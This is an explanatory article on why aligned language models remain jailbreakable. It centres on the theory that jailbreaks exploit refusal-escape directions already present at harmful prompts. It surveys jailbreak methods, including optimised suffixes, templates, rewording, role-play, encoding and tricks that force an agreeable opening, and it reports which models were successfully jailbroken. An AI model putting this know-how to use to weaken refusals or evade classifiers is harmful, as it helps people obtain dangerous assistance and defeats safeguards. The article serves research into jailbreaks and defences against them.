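# Do successful jailbreaks exploit refusal-escape directions already present at harmful inputs?

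## How a model refuses, and what a jailbreak changes

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it piece by piece. Developers train the models behind chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer system. A model trained this way is called aligned. A jailbreak is a modified prompt that gets an aligned model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The modification can reword the request or add text to it, but the substance of the request stays the same.

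Something inside the model must differ between refusing a plain harmful request and answering a jailbroken version of it. Perhaps certain small changes to the plain request would already push the model toward answering, and the jailbreak pushes the same way. Or perhaps the jailbreak triggers a separate computation that plays no part when the model processes the plain request. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) argue for the first view in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*. They define refusal-escape directions as small changes to the input that move a model toward answering without changing how it interprets the harmful content, and they suggest that successful jailbreaks exploit these directions rather than "creating a separate mechanism". If they are right, a developer could look for the weakness at the plain request, before anyone has written the jailbreak.

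### How safety training produces refusal

A model first learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large collection of writing. Refusal comes mainly from the training that follows. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest method, trainers show the model prompts together with the responses they want and adjust its parameters until those responses become more probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that this training minimises:

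L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to yₙ are the pieces of the desired response in order, and π_θ is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives each piece, given everything before it. E is the average over a mixture of ordinary prompts with helpful responses and harmful prompts with refusals. The first word of a refusal adds 2.30 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.1, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. The formula contains no term for harm, so the model must learn from the examples which features of a prompt call for a refusal.

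A model can learn to refuse from few examples. The same paper cites a 2023 result by Bianchi and colleagues that when refusals make up about 5% of the training examples, the model often responds safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. One likely reason is that safety training does not have to teach the model what harm is. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, who found that models can recognise harmfulness before any safety training, which then ties this recognition to refusal. On this account, refusing has two parts, recognising that a request is harmful and declining it, and a jailbreak could in principle interfere with either.

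Other methods use preferences between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training pushes the language model toward responses that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning.

Safety training can also teach a model to reject harmless requests, which is called false refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits a safety response into a refusal statement and a rationale that explains the refusal. It found that the refusal statement contributes significantly to false refusal, and that formulaic openings make models more sensitive to superficial cues even without explicit refusal wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces false refusals to cues that the model learned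 from harmful training examples. Words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" can trigger refusal, although they are harmless in technical work with SQL, a database language. Both papers concern harmless requests, so neither is direct evidence about jailbreaks. But they make it plausible that refusal depends partly on wording, in which case rewording a harmful request could weaken refusal without changing what the request means.

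Aligned models also differ in how they compute refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with each of three methods: supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies a safety decision, and a form of preference optimisation. The method changed the internal computation, and training on reasoning produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in all three models. The order of training can also matter. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models lost a good deal of general capability when they learned to refuse harmful requests before learning to decline questions beyond their knowledge, but the opposite order preserved it. Refusal seems to share computation with the model's other abilities, and a result about one model's refusals may not apply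 to another's.

Some developers have also stopped treating refusal as the only aim. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, which focuses on whether the output is safe. A model trained this second way may give a cautious partial answer, which doesn't fit neatly on a scale from refusing to answering. Chen and colleagues use the older contrast between refusing and answering. Each of their cases pairs a harmful prompt that the model refuses with a jailbreak that it answers.

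### Four kinds of jailbreak

An optimised suffix is a string of text added after an unchanged harmful request. An algorithm chooses the string, which can look like nonsense to a human reader, by trial and calculation. GCG, the best-known method of this kind, uses the model's gradients (explained below) to guide the search. It is one of five attacks that Chen and colleagues analyse.

A wrapping template is a block of text with a slot for the request, and it can be reused for many requests. GPTFuzzer, another of the five, randomly varies existing templates and keeps the variants that a judge model rates as effective. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates candidates over many rounds, to find prompts that read more naturally than an optimised suffix.

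Rewriting attacks change the wording of the request itself. ReNeLLM rephrases the request and sets it inside a plausible scenario while keeping its harmful meaning. TAP, the last of the five, has a second language model propose candidate prompts and discards the unpromising ones as it goes.

Role-play prompts, as Kumari describes them in *Explained*, ask a model to act as a fictional character or an expert who is exempt from the usual restrictions, so that the harmful request looks like part of a performance. These kinds of jailbreak overlap, since a template may contain a role and a rewritten request may sit inside a story. Practical attacks often combine several techniques.

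Current models are still vulnerable to such attacks, some much more than others. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used random search to look for jailbreaks in four flagship models in July 2026. They found 63 for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro that each worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one field of misuse, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. However, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak has since gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

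Results like these concern more than the model's own refusals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes training a model to refuse from using classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the exchange and block harmful requests or outputs. A classifier can therefore block a jailbreak that the model alone would have answered. The dispute about refusal-escape directions concerns only the model.

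### From text to numbers

Asking whether a weakness "already surrounds" a request only makes sense if two prompts can be near each other. The model turns text into numbers, which can differ by small amounts, whereas written text changes at least a word at a time.

Software first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A table then maps each token to its embedding, the vector (list of numbers) that represents the token when it enters the model. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, but if they had only two, a three-token prompt might become the rows (0.5, 1.0), (−0.2, 0.3) and (0.9, −0.4), which form a matrix with one row per token. Adding a two-token suffix would add two rows, and swapping one word for another would replace a row.

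The numbers in these rows can vary continuously, although tokens are discrete. The point halfway between the first and third rows is (0.7, 0.3), and a model can process it even though it may not match any token. Chen and colleagues treat a jailbreak as a continuous change that starts from the harmful prompt's embedding matrix, so much of their analysis concerns inputs that don't correspond to any text.

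From the embeddings the model computes a series of hidden states, the vectors for the tokens between its layers. If X is the embedding matrix and Fₜ is the model's block number t, the chain is

H⁽⁰⁾ = X,  H⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Fₜ(H⁽ᵗ⁾)

and it ends in the final hidden state H⁽ᵀ⁾. In the models that Chen and colleagues study, each layer adds corrections to the vectors it receives. A token that arrives as (1.0, 2.0) and gets the correction (0.5, −1.0) leaves as (1.5, 1.0). One component, self-attention, makes the correction for a token depend on other tokens in the prompt, which is how a few added words can affect the computation for all the text that follows them.

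The final hidden state of the last token determines how the response begins. The model converts it into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the probability of each token is proportional to e raised to its logit. Suppose there were only two possible first tokens, one that begins a refusal and has a logit of 3, and one that begins an answer and has a logit of 1. The probability of the refusal token would be e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. If the logits were swapped, it would be about 0.12. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, so adding 10 to both would change neither probability.

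Chen and colleagues use the logits to define moving "toward answering". For each pair of prompts, they subtract the logits after the plain harmful request from the logits after the jailbreak. In the two-token example, this gives (1, 3) − (3, 1) = (−2, 2), so the refusal token's logit falls and the answer token's rises. They then map this difference back through the model's output layer to get the answer-versus-refusal direction Y in the final hidden state. Y is a convenient but imperfect stand-in for behaviour, because a response can open agreeably and still end in a refusal.

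### Directions, projections and gradients

A direction in a vector space is a vector of length 1 that indicates which way to move. For example, Y = (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The extent of a hidden state (2, 1) along Y is the sum of the products of their matching entries, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The projection of the hidden state onto Y is Y multiplied by this extent, 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting the projection from the hidden state leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to Y and so has no extent along it. The same arithmetic works for matrices, with the products of matching entries summed over the whole matrix. The theory of refusal-escape directions discards the projection and keeps the remainder.

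A gradient lists how fast an output of the model changes when each number in the input changes slightly. Suppose the output is s, the extent of the final hidden state along Y, and that for a one-token prompt with embedding (a, b) the whole network computes s = a² − 3b. At (2, 1) the gradient is (4, −3). Raising a by 0.01 should then raise s by about 0.04, and the true increase is 0.0401. A change of (0.03, 0.04) is perpendicular to the gradient, so to first order it should leave s unchanged; the true increase is 0.0009.

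The approximation is accurate only for small changes. If a increases by 1, the gradient predicts an increase of 4, but the actual increase is 5. A real network is far more nonlinear than this toy formula, so the gradient at the harmful prompt may not describe what happens at a distant jailbreak.

For a real prompt, the gradient is a matrix of the same shape as X, with one row per token. Chen and colleagues write it as J∗Y. The Jacobian J contains the rate of change of every number in the final hidden state with respect to every number in the input, and its transpose, J∗, maps the direction Y back to the input. J∗Y is the model's input sensitivity, which gives the small changes to the embeddings that would move the final hidden state fastest along Y.

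### Reading a signal and changing it

If a model's hidden state extends far along some direction whenever the model refuses and hardly at all when it answers, that direction correlates with refusal. Researchers often establish such correlations with a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a typical probe, trained on equal numbers of hidden states from refusals and non-refusals. The non-refusals came from harmless prompts. If the refused prompts are all harmful, a probe can succeed by detecting harmful subject matter, even if the model doesn't use that signal to decide whether to refuse.

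An intervention tests this by changing the signal and then running the rest of the model. A researcher might take the hidden state (2, 1) from the example above, replace it with (0.8, −0.6) so that nothing remains along Y, and see whether the response changes. Experiments like this identified a refusal direction, whose removal stops a model refusing. They need controls because a large enough change to the hidden states will disrupt almost any behaviour. A change of the same size along a random direction should not have the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues found that a model's architecture also affects how reliably refusal can be steered.

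A jailbreak is an intervention on the prompt, so its success shows that the new text caused the model to answer. But the new text changes many internal signals at once, and comparing a refused prompt with its jailbreak cannot by itself identify which signal made the difference.

Gradients fall somewhere between reading and intervening. Because J∗Y comes from the model's actual computation, it correctly gives how a tiny change to the embeddings affects the signal along Y. It does not establish whether that signal controls refusal, or whether a complete jailbreak succeeds because of it. Chen and colleagues leave two of the necessary tests to future work. One would compare successful jailbreaks with failed attempts and with harmless prompt changes, to see whether the pattern appears only when a jailbreak succeeds. The other would suppress the refusal-escape directions and measure whether fewer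 jailbreaks succeed.

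## The competing hypotheses and what each predicts

Early explanations of jailbreaks focused on training. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that safety training fails in two ways, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Later work builds on these ideas, but researchers who have since looked inside the models disagree about what a successful jailbreak does there.

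### Two failures of safety training

A prompt exploits competing objectives when refusing it would conflict with something else that the model learned to do, such as following instructions or producing natural text. The conflict is visible in the objective that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4. In simplified form, training maximises

reward − β × (divergence from the earlier model) − γ × (loss on ordinary text)

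The reward reflects what people prefer, including safe behaviour. The other terms penalise the model for drifting from its earlier version and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text, and β and γ set the size of these penalties. If, after some unusual prompt, refusing adds 1 more to the reward than answering does but also adds 1.5 more to the penalties, training favours answering.

Some jailbreaks set up such a conflict by asking the model to open with an agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, and training discourages the model from refusing harmless instructions. Once the model has written the phrase, it is unlikely to refuse, because such abrupt reversals are rare in ordinary text. Other jailbreaks forbid the usual wording of a refusal, which makes the model more likely to open with words that lead into an answer.

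Mismatched generalisation arises because safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pretraining. If a harmful request is written in an encoding that pretraining covered but safety training did not, the model may be able to decode the request without having learned to refuse it. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve this problem and might make it worse. For example, GPT-4 could follow requests in an encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not decode, so the more capable model had a weakness that the other lacked. Increasing model size would not remove competing objectives either, because they come from the training objective itself.

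Both ideas are still in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that attacks a model resists individually can succeed in combination, because safety training did not cover the combination. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, while encoding tricks did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. Encoding attacks also fail when the model cannot read the request, so their lower rates do not necessarily mean that models have learned to refuse encoded requests.

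Wei and colleagues could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because they had no access to the internals of the models they tested. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the specific reasons for these failures as not well enough understood. There are five main accounts of how a gap in training could show up inside the model.

Two of the five accounts concern what changes inside the model. It may represent the request as less harmful, or it may still represent the harm but no longer refuse. Another two concern where that change becomes possible. Small changes to the original request may already weaken refusal, or the finished jailbreak may set up a computation with no counterpart near that request. The fifth account is that different attacks use different features, with no shared mechanism. Since these accounts answer different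 questions, several can be true of the same jailbreak.

A toy formula helps distinguish the hypotheses. Let h be the harmfulness the model assigns to a request, and c the strength of any cues in the prompt that favour answering. The model refuses whenever its refusal score, r = 2h − c, is above 1. The plain request has h = 1 and c = 0, so r = 2 and the model refuses.

### Less apparent harm, or harm without refusal

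A jailbreak that lowers h to 0.4 brings r down to 0.8, and the model answers. Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, proposed that different kinds of jailbreak may share a mechanism that reduces the model's perception of harm. The model must still understand the request well enough to answer it, so the claim is only that it no longer recognizes the request as harmful.

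If this is right, the hidden states of successful jailbreaks should resemble those of harmless requests. *JailbreakLens* (2024) describes a cluster probe that can test this. It classifies a prompt by whether its hidden state is closer to the average for harmful prompts or for safe ones. Restoring the harmfulness signal to its original level should also bring the refusal back. A successful jailbreak that left the signal unchanged would be a counterexample.

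*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such counterexamples exist. In this account, a model represents harmfulness mainly at the last token of the user's text, and refusal mainly at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that the chat format adds. A jailbreak can therefore weaken refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. In the toy formula, h stays at 1 while c rises to 1.5, which gives r = 0.5.

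The cues here outweigh the harmfulness signal, but a jailbreak might instead cut the link between harm and refusal, as in a formula such as r = 2h(1 − c), where h has no effect once c reaches 1. Strengthening the harmfulness signal could distinguish the two cases. It should restore refusal if the cues only outweigh the signal, but make no difference if the link is cut.

Competing objectives fit most naturally with the explanation that harm no longer leads to refusal, because the model can represent a request as harmful and still follow the instruction. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) describes the competition as one between attention heads, the units that make up self-attention. It tests a head by setting its output to zero during jailbreak attempts. If more attacks then succeed, the head is a safety head, and if fewer succeed, it is a continuation head. Mismatched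 generalisation is harder to place, because an unfamiliar encoding might keep the model from representing the text as harmful, or the model might represent the harm without having learned to refuse text of that kind.

A single jailbreak can also do a little of both. With h = 0.8 and c = 1, r is 0.6, although neither change alone would have brought r below 1. The mechanism may also vary between attacks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that persuasive rewording can make a request look harmless to the model, while suffixes and templates mostly weaken the refusal signal.

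The two accounts are easy to confuse. If the hidden state at the last token of the prompt mainly encodes refusal, as Zhao and colleagues maintain, a jailbreak and a harmless request may look similar there simply because the model answers both. Earlier studies often took this similarity as a sign that the model represented the jailbreak as less harmful.

### A route that already exists, or one that the jailbreak creates

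Ideally, refusal would depend only on a request's harmful meaning, so no small change that preserved the meaning would weaken it. In Chen, Liu and Cao's account, a refusal-escape direction is one in which a small shift from the original request weakens refusal while preserving the harmful meaning. In the toy formula, raising c by 0.1 at the plain request lowers r from 2 to 1.9, although h has not changed. Chen and colleagues propose that a jailbreak accumulates many such shifts until the model answers.

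The refusal-escape account predicts that refusal-escape directions already exist at the plain harmful request and that the changes that make up a successful jailbreak align with them. If jailbreaks depend on these directions, weakening them at the plain request should also make jailbreaks fail.

Harm without refusal can be one form of this account, because the cues in the toy formula leave the harmfulness signal intact and already affect refusal at the plain request. Less apparent harm is harder to fit. Lowering h also weakens refusal from the start, but Chen and colleagues' definition of a refusal-escape direction excludes changes to the model's interpretation of the harmful content. A jailbreak that worked only by lowering h could therefore exploit a weakness that was already present without using a refusal-escape direction.

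The opposite view is that the finished jailbreak sets up a computation with no counterpart near the original request. Suppose the cues have no effect until they pass a threshold:

r = 2h − 3 × max(0, c − 1)

Raising c by 0.1 at the plain request leaves r at 2, so there is no escape direction there, but a jailbreak with c = 1.6 lowers r to 0.2. If real jailbreaks worked like this, the components responsible for the answer should have little or no influence on refusal at the plain request, and refusal should weaken abruptly at some point between the plain request and the jailbreak. This account is also compatible with harm without refusal, since h stays at 1 throughout.

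Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) come closest to defending this view in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, where they argue that successful jailbreaks fundamentally alter a model's computation by sending it along different paths. However, they compare each attack with a harmless request, often on an unrelated subject, rather than with the plain harmful request that the model refuses. A difference in paths could therefore come from the harmful subject matter, which the attack shares with the refused request.

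Other studies identify components that are important during a jailbreak. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that optimised suffixes dominate the attention of the last few tokens before the response and reduce the influence of the request. Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues, in *Circuit Discovery Helps To Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, look for circuits, or sets of connected components, that produce agreeable responses to jailbreak prompts. Such components could be inactive near the plain request, as the threshold example requires, or they could equally have a small effect there that the jailbreak magnifies, which would support Chen and colleagues' account.

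Encoded requests seem the most likely place to find a computation of this kind. They may share almost no tokens with the original, so it isn't obvious that a model processes anything similar near the plain request. None of the five attacks that Chen and colleagues analyse relies mainly on encoding, so their evidence leaves out much of mismatched generalisation.

### One route or many

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) concludes that jailbreaks rely on different internal mechanisms and that no single direction explains them all. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, also doubt that one explanation will cover every case. They point out that the same strategy may work for requests about violence but fail for requests about cyberattacks, and propose explaining each successful jailbreak separately.

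On this account, a probe that predicts the success of one kind of attack should do poorly on others, and a repair that stops one kind should not stop the others. Successful transfer between unrelated attacks would be evidence against the account. Ball and colleagues tentatively interpret such transfer as a sign of similar internal mechanisms.

Different attacks can use different directions that are all already present at the harmful input. For example, if refusal is r = 2h − c₁ − c₂, a role-play prompt might raise c₁ and an optimised suffix might raise c₂, and increasing either would already weaken refusal at the plain request. Chen and colleagues' definition doesn't require different attacks to share a direction.

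Attacks can also differ at one stage of the computation and be similar at another. Two jailbreaks might activate unrelated features in the early layers that both reduce the same refusal signal in later layers. Any claim that attacks do or do not share a route therefore needs to specify the layers it covers.

### Four claims inside "already present"

Chen and colleagues describe jailbreaks as exploiting directions "already visible at harmful inputs". That phrase could express any of four claims, and evidence for one may not show whether the others are true.

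The weakest claim is that an escape direction exists at the harmful prompt, meaning that R, the refusal-escape direction there, is not zero. Finding R = 0 at a prompt for which a jailbreak succeeds would refute it. But an exact zero would be surprising, because a real network responds at least slightly to almost any change in its input. A more useful test is whether R is large compared with the effect of irrelevant changes, or with its value at prompts that nobody has managed to jailbreak.

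A stronger claim is that the jailbreak keeps using the same direction. The model is nonlinear, so R can change from point to point on the way to the jailbreak. Suppose c₁ weakens refusal near the plain request but soon stops having any effect, and c₂ then weakens it instead. Every point would have an escape direction, but the cosine between the early and late directions would be 0, meaning they are perpendicular, whereas it would be 1 if they coincided. A cosine near 0 in a real model would refute the claim that the jailbreak follows the direction found at the harmful prompt.

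The third claim is that escape directions account for most of the change from refusing to answering. If X(η) is the input after a proportion η of the path from the harmful prompt to the jailbreak, and X′(η) is its rate of change, the share is

∫ ⟨X′(η), R(X(η))⟩ dη / ∫ ⟨X′(η), J∗Y(X(η))⟩ dη

The brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. The denominator is the total movement along the answer-versus-refusal direction Y, and the numerator is the part due to escape directions. In the original toy formula, a jailbreak that moves h from 1 to 0.8 and c from 0 to 1 lowers r by 1.4. The cues account for 1 of that 1.4, or about 71%. A share well below half would refute the claim.

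A high share does not establish that an escape direction was present from the start. In the threshold formula with h fixed at 1, the whole drop in r comes from the cues, so the share is 100%, even though there was no escape direction at the plain request. Chen and colleagues measure the share at selected points along the path, and that measurement alone could not rule out a computation that appears only partway through.

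The last claim is that these directions are enough to produce a jailbreak. Researchers could test this by starting from the harmful prompt, moving the embeddings only along escape directions, and letting the model write a full response. If the model still refuses, starts to comply and then refuses, or loses track of the request, something else must contribute to a successful jailbreak. Even if the model complies fully, the test wouldn't show that an attacker could achieve the same result, because an attacker can only type text and can't move the embeddings directly.

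Suppressing the directions and checking whether the jailbreak still works tests whether the jailbreak depends on them. The directions could be enough to produce an answer without being necessary, if the model has a second route that takes over when the first is blocked.

### What would count as a new mechanism

Chen and colleagues' claim also depends on what counts as a separate mechanism. If a new mechanism meant new weights (the numbers a model learns in training), no jailbreak could create one, because a prompt changes what the model computes but not its weights. Every jailbreak would then use what is already in the model, and saying so would not explain how jailbreaks work.

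The contrast can be tested if a mechanism is a set of internal components, such as particular attention heads. Researchers could disable a component that is important during the jailbreak and measure the effect at the jailbreak, the plain request, and small variations of that request. If the component affects the balance between refusing and answering in all of these cases, the jailbreak is using a mechanism that was already active. If it matters only at the jailbreak, the mechanism is in a real sense new. Chen and colleagues divide the escape direction by type of operation and add up each type's contributions across all layers. A jailbreak that switched from one set of attention heads to another would still appear under self-attention, so this test would need a finer division.

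Features, the patterns in hidden states that represent particular concepts, allow a similar test but need more care. A role-play prompt will activate fiction-related features that the plain request does not, but this shows only that the text is different. These features would count as a new mechanism only if they caused the model to answer and small changes around the plain request could not produce the same effect. Failed role-play prompts are a useful comparison because they should activate many of the same features without getting an answer.

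In an intermediate case, familiar components interact in an unfamiliar way. Each might affect refusal only slightly at the plain request, while the jailbreak succeeds because two of them are strongly active together. If r = 2h − 0.1c₁ − 0.1c₂ − c₁c₂, raising either cue to 1 lowers r only from 2 to 1.9, but raising both lowers it to 0.8 and the model answers. Both escape directions were present at the start, but most of the drop comes from their interaction. Whether this counts as a new mechanism is partly a matter of definition, but either way, a developer who measured only the small effects at the plain request would underestimate the danger.

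## How refusal-escape directions are defined and where they arise

To check whether escape directions are already present at a harmful prompt, researchers need a rule for computing them. Chen and colleagues start from the model's input sensitivity, J∗Y, and subtract the part that would also change how the model interprets the harmful content. The remainder is the refusal-escape direction (RED), which they can then trace back to the operations in the network that produce it.

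### A jailbreak as a continuous path

Chen and colleagues describe a jailbreak as a continuous curve, X(η), that runs from the embedding matrix of the plain harmful prompt, X(η₀), to that of its jailbreak, X(η⋆). The two matrices need the same number of rows, so Chen and colleagues insert a row of zeros as a placeholder wherever one prompt lacks a token that the other has.

At each point, ⟨X′(η), J∗Y⟩ is the rate at which the model moves toward answering. Adding up these rates along the whole curve gives

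∫ ⟨X′(η), J∗Y(X(η))⟩ dη = ⟨H⁽ᵀ⁾(X(η⋆)), Y⟩ − ⟨H⁽ᵀ⁾(X(η₀)), Y⟩

The right-hand side is the difference between the jailbreak and the plain prompt in how far the final hidden state extends along Y. On this view, a jailbreak succeeds if the difference is large enough to take the model from refusing to answering. The total is the same for every curve between the two prompts because the right-hand side depends only on the end points. The share that comes from RED can vary with the curve, so a measured share applies only to the curve used to measure it.

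The curve must also preserve the harmful meaning at almost every point. Even if the plain prompt and the jailbreak ask for the same thing, the curve between them could pass through inputs that mean something else.

Experiments on inputs that match no text suggest that this could happen. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) gave existing models embeddings partway between those of two tokens. The models treated these embeddings as meaningful and distinct from either token. The researchers also asked Llama 3 to count the fruits in a sentence that repeated "apple" four times, while gradually reducing the attention weight on those tokens. The model's top answer fell from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. Across 200 such counting tasks, they found on average 190% more distinct answers than expected from a model that treats tokens as indivisible.

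Models therefore respond to in-between inputs in an orderly way, so it is reasonable to study points along a curve. But an input between a harmful prompt and its jailbreak may have a meaning that neither has.

### Sensitivity to refusal and sensitivity to harm

A very small network is enough to show the rest of the construction. Suppose the prompt is a single token with embedding (a, b), and the network computes the final hidden state (p, q), where p = a + 0.5b and q = b. The Jacobian J then has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1). If Y is (0.6, 0.8), the extent of the final hidden state along Y is

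s = 0.6p + 0.8q = 0.6(a + 0.5b) + 0.8b = 0.6a + 1.1b

The input sensitivity J∗Y is therefore (0.6, 1.1). The transpose of J has rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), and multiplying it by Y gives the same result.

This network is linear, so its Jacobian is the same at every input. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) notes that the exact Jacobian of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, depends on the prompt, partly because its attention pattern does. A developer would therefore have to recompute J∗Y for every harmful prompt.

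A single direction Y may also be too simple. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* examined how safety fine-tuning shifted the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and found that one dominant direction governed refusal, but several smaller directions also contributed to the model's safety behaviour. Chen and colleagues allow for this by letting Y range over a subspace, the set of all combinations of some chosen directions. Each direction in the subspace then has its own RED.

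They also use a subspace, U, to describe sensitivity to harm. They assume that, close to a harmful prompt, the model's interpretation of the harmful content responds to first order only to changes within U. If U in the small network consists of all multiples of (1, 0), changing a alters how the model interprets the harm, but changing b does not. In general, a change preserves the interpretation if it is perpendicular to every direction in U.

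U can vary from one input to the next. Suppose the model's estimate of harm for an input (a, b) were a² + b². At (1, 0) the gradient of this estimate is (2, 0), so a small change to b preserves the estimate to first order. Moving to (1, 0.1) raises it only from 1 to 1.01, but moving to (1, 1) doubles it to 2. To keep the estimate at exactly 1, a path would have to follow the unit circle, and U changes along that circle. A straight line can therefore start in a direction that preserves the meaning and still end at an input with a different meaning.

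### The part of the sensitivity outside U

The definition of RED combines these two kinds of sensitivity:

R_Y(X) = P_U⊥(J∗Y)

Here P_U⊥ removes a vector's projection onto U. In the small network, the projection of (0.6, 1.1) onto U is (0.6, 0), which leaves R = (0, 1.1). Raising b by a small amount therefore increases s by 1.1 times that amount, while a, which carries the harm, stays the same.

If refusal depended only on the harmful meaning, J∗Y would lie entirely inside U and R would be zero. Chen and colleagues call a nonzero R a structural vulnerability because it means refusal also depends on something else.

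In their Proposition 1, they prove that among changes that leave U untouched, only the part along RED affects the signal along Y at first order. The reason is short. A small change ΔX moves the signal by ⟨ΔX, J∗Y⟩. If A is the part of J∗Y inside U and R is the remainder, then

⟨ΔX, J∗Y⟩ = ⟨ΔX, A⟩ + ⟨ΔX, R⟩

A change ΔX that leaves U unchanged is perpendicular to A, so the term with A is zero. The remaining term, ⟨ΔX, R⟩, depends only on the component of ΔX along R.

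In the small network, the change (0, 0.1) raises p by 0.05 and q by 0.1. The signal then rises by 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.11, which equals 0.1 × 1.1, as the proposition requires. Suppose the embedding also had a third number, c, that the network ignored. R would be (0, 1.1, 0), and changing c would also preserve the harmful meaning but would not affect the signal.

The proposition covers only first-order effects. A large enough change perpendicular to R can still make the model answer, as in the earlier example of cues that have no effect until they pass a threshold.

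### Tracing RED back through the network

Chen and colleagues also examine why J∗Y is not contained in U. They carry U forward from the input and Y backward from the final hidden state, and compare the two at every block.

Going forward, they start with U₀ = U and apply

Uₜ₊₁ = JₜUₜ

where Jₜ is the Jacobian of block t. Uₜ contains the directions in which changes within U move the hidden state by the time they reach block t. Going backward, they start with G_T = Y and apply

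Gₜ = Jₜ∗Gₜ₊₁

Gₜ gives the small changes to the hidden state before block t that would move the signal along Y fastest. When the calculation reaches the input, G₀ is J∗Y. At each step they split this sensitivity into a part Aₜ inside Uₜ and a remainder Rₜ perpendicular to it:

Gₜ = Aₜ + Rₜ

R₀ is RED, so we need to trace how the remainder builds up going backward through the blocks. Carrying Aₜ₊₁ and the remainder Rₜ₊₁ back through block t gives Gₜ = Jₜ∗Aₜ₊₁ + Jₜ∗Rₜ₊₁.

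The term Jₜ∗Rₜ₊₁ is always perpendicular to Uₜ. For any direction u in Uₜ,

⟨Jₜ∗Rₜ₊₁, u⟩ = ⟨Rₜ₊₁, Jₜu⟩ = 0

because Jₜu lies in Uₜ₊₁, and Rₜ₊₁ is perpendicular to everything there. What was outside the harm-sensitive directions at the block's output therefore stays outside them at its input.

Nothing guarantees the converse. Part of Jₜ∗Aₜ₊₁ can end up outside Uₜ, even though Aₜ₊₁ was inside Uₜ₊₁. Chen and colleagues' name for that part is the leakage source, Bₜ = P_Uₜ⊥(Jₜ∗Aₜ₊₁). The remainder at each block is the new leakage plus whatever arrives from later blocks:

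Rₜ = Bₜ + Jₜ∗Rₜ₊₁

At the final hidden state nothing arrives from later, and the remainder R_T is just the part of Y outside U_T. This is the terminal source. Applying the formula block by block down to the input gives

RED = B₀ + J₀∗B₁ + J₀∗J₁∗B₂ + … + J∗R_T

Each leakage source appears here after the earlier blocks have carried it back to the input, which can stretch, shrink or rotate it.

The small network has only one block. J maps (1, 0) to itself, so U₁, like U, consists of the multiples of (1, 0). Y splits into A₁ = (0.6, 0) and R₁ = (0, 0.8). Carrying A₁ back gives J∗A₁ = (0.6, 0.3), of which (0.6, 0) lies in U and (0, 0.3) leaks out. Carrying R₁ back gives (0, 0.8). The parts outside U add up to RED = (0, 1.1), with 0.3 from leakage and 0.8 from the terminal source.

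In a forward pass, raising b by 0.1 adds 0.03 to the signal through p and 0.08 through q. Changes to a also move p but never q, so the 0.03 travels along a direction shared with harm-related changes, while the 0.08 travels along a separate one. Chen and colleagues accordingly interpret leakage as a way to modulate how much the harm interpretation influences refusal, and the terminal source as a side-channel that affects refusal directly.

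Dividing the network into two blocks shows how leakage accumulates. If the first block adds 0.2b to a and the second adds another 0.3b, together they compute the same p and q as before. The first block leaks 0.12 and the second 0.18, for the same total of 0.3, and the terminal contribution is still 0.8. How a given network is divided affects only where the leakage appears. The terminal contribution stays the same because it depends only on Y, U and the Jacobian of the whole network.

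Either kind of source can produce RED on its own. If Y were (1, 0), it would lie inside U₁, so the terminal source would be zero. J∗Y would then be (1, 0.5), and leakage alone would make RED (0, 0.5). If instead b had no influence on p, there would be no leakage, and RED would be (0, 0.8).

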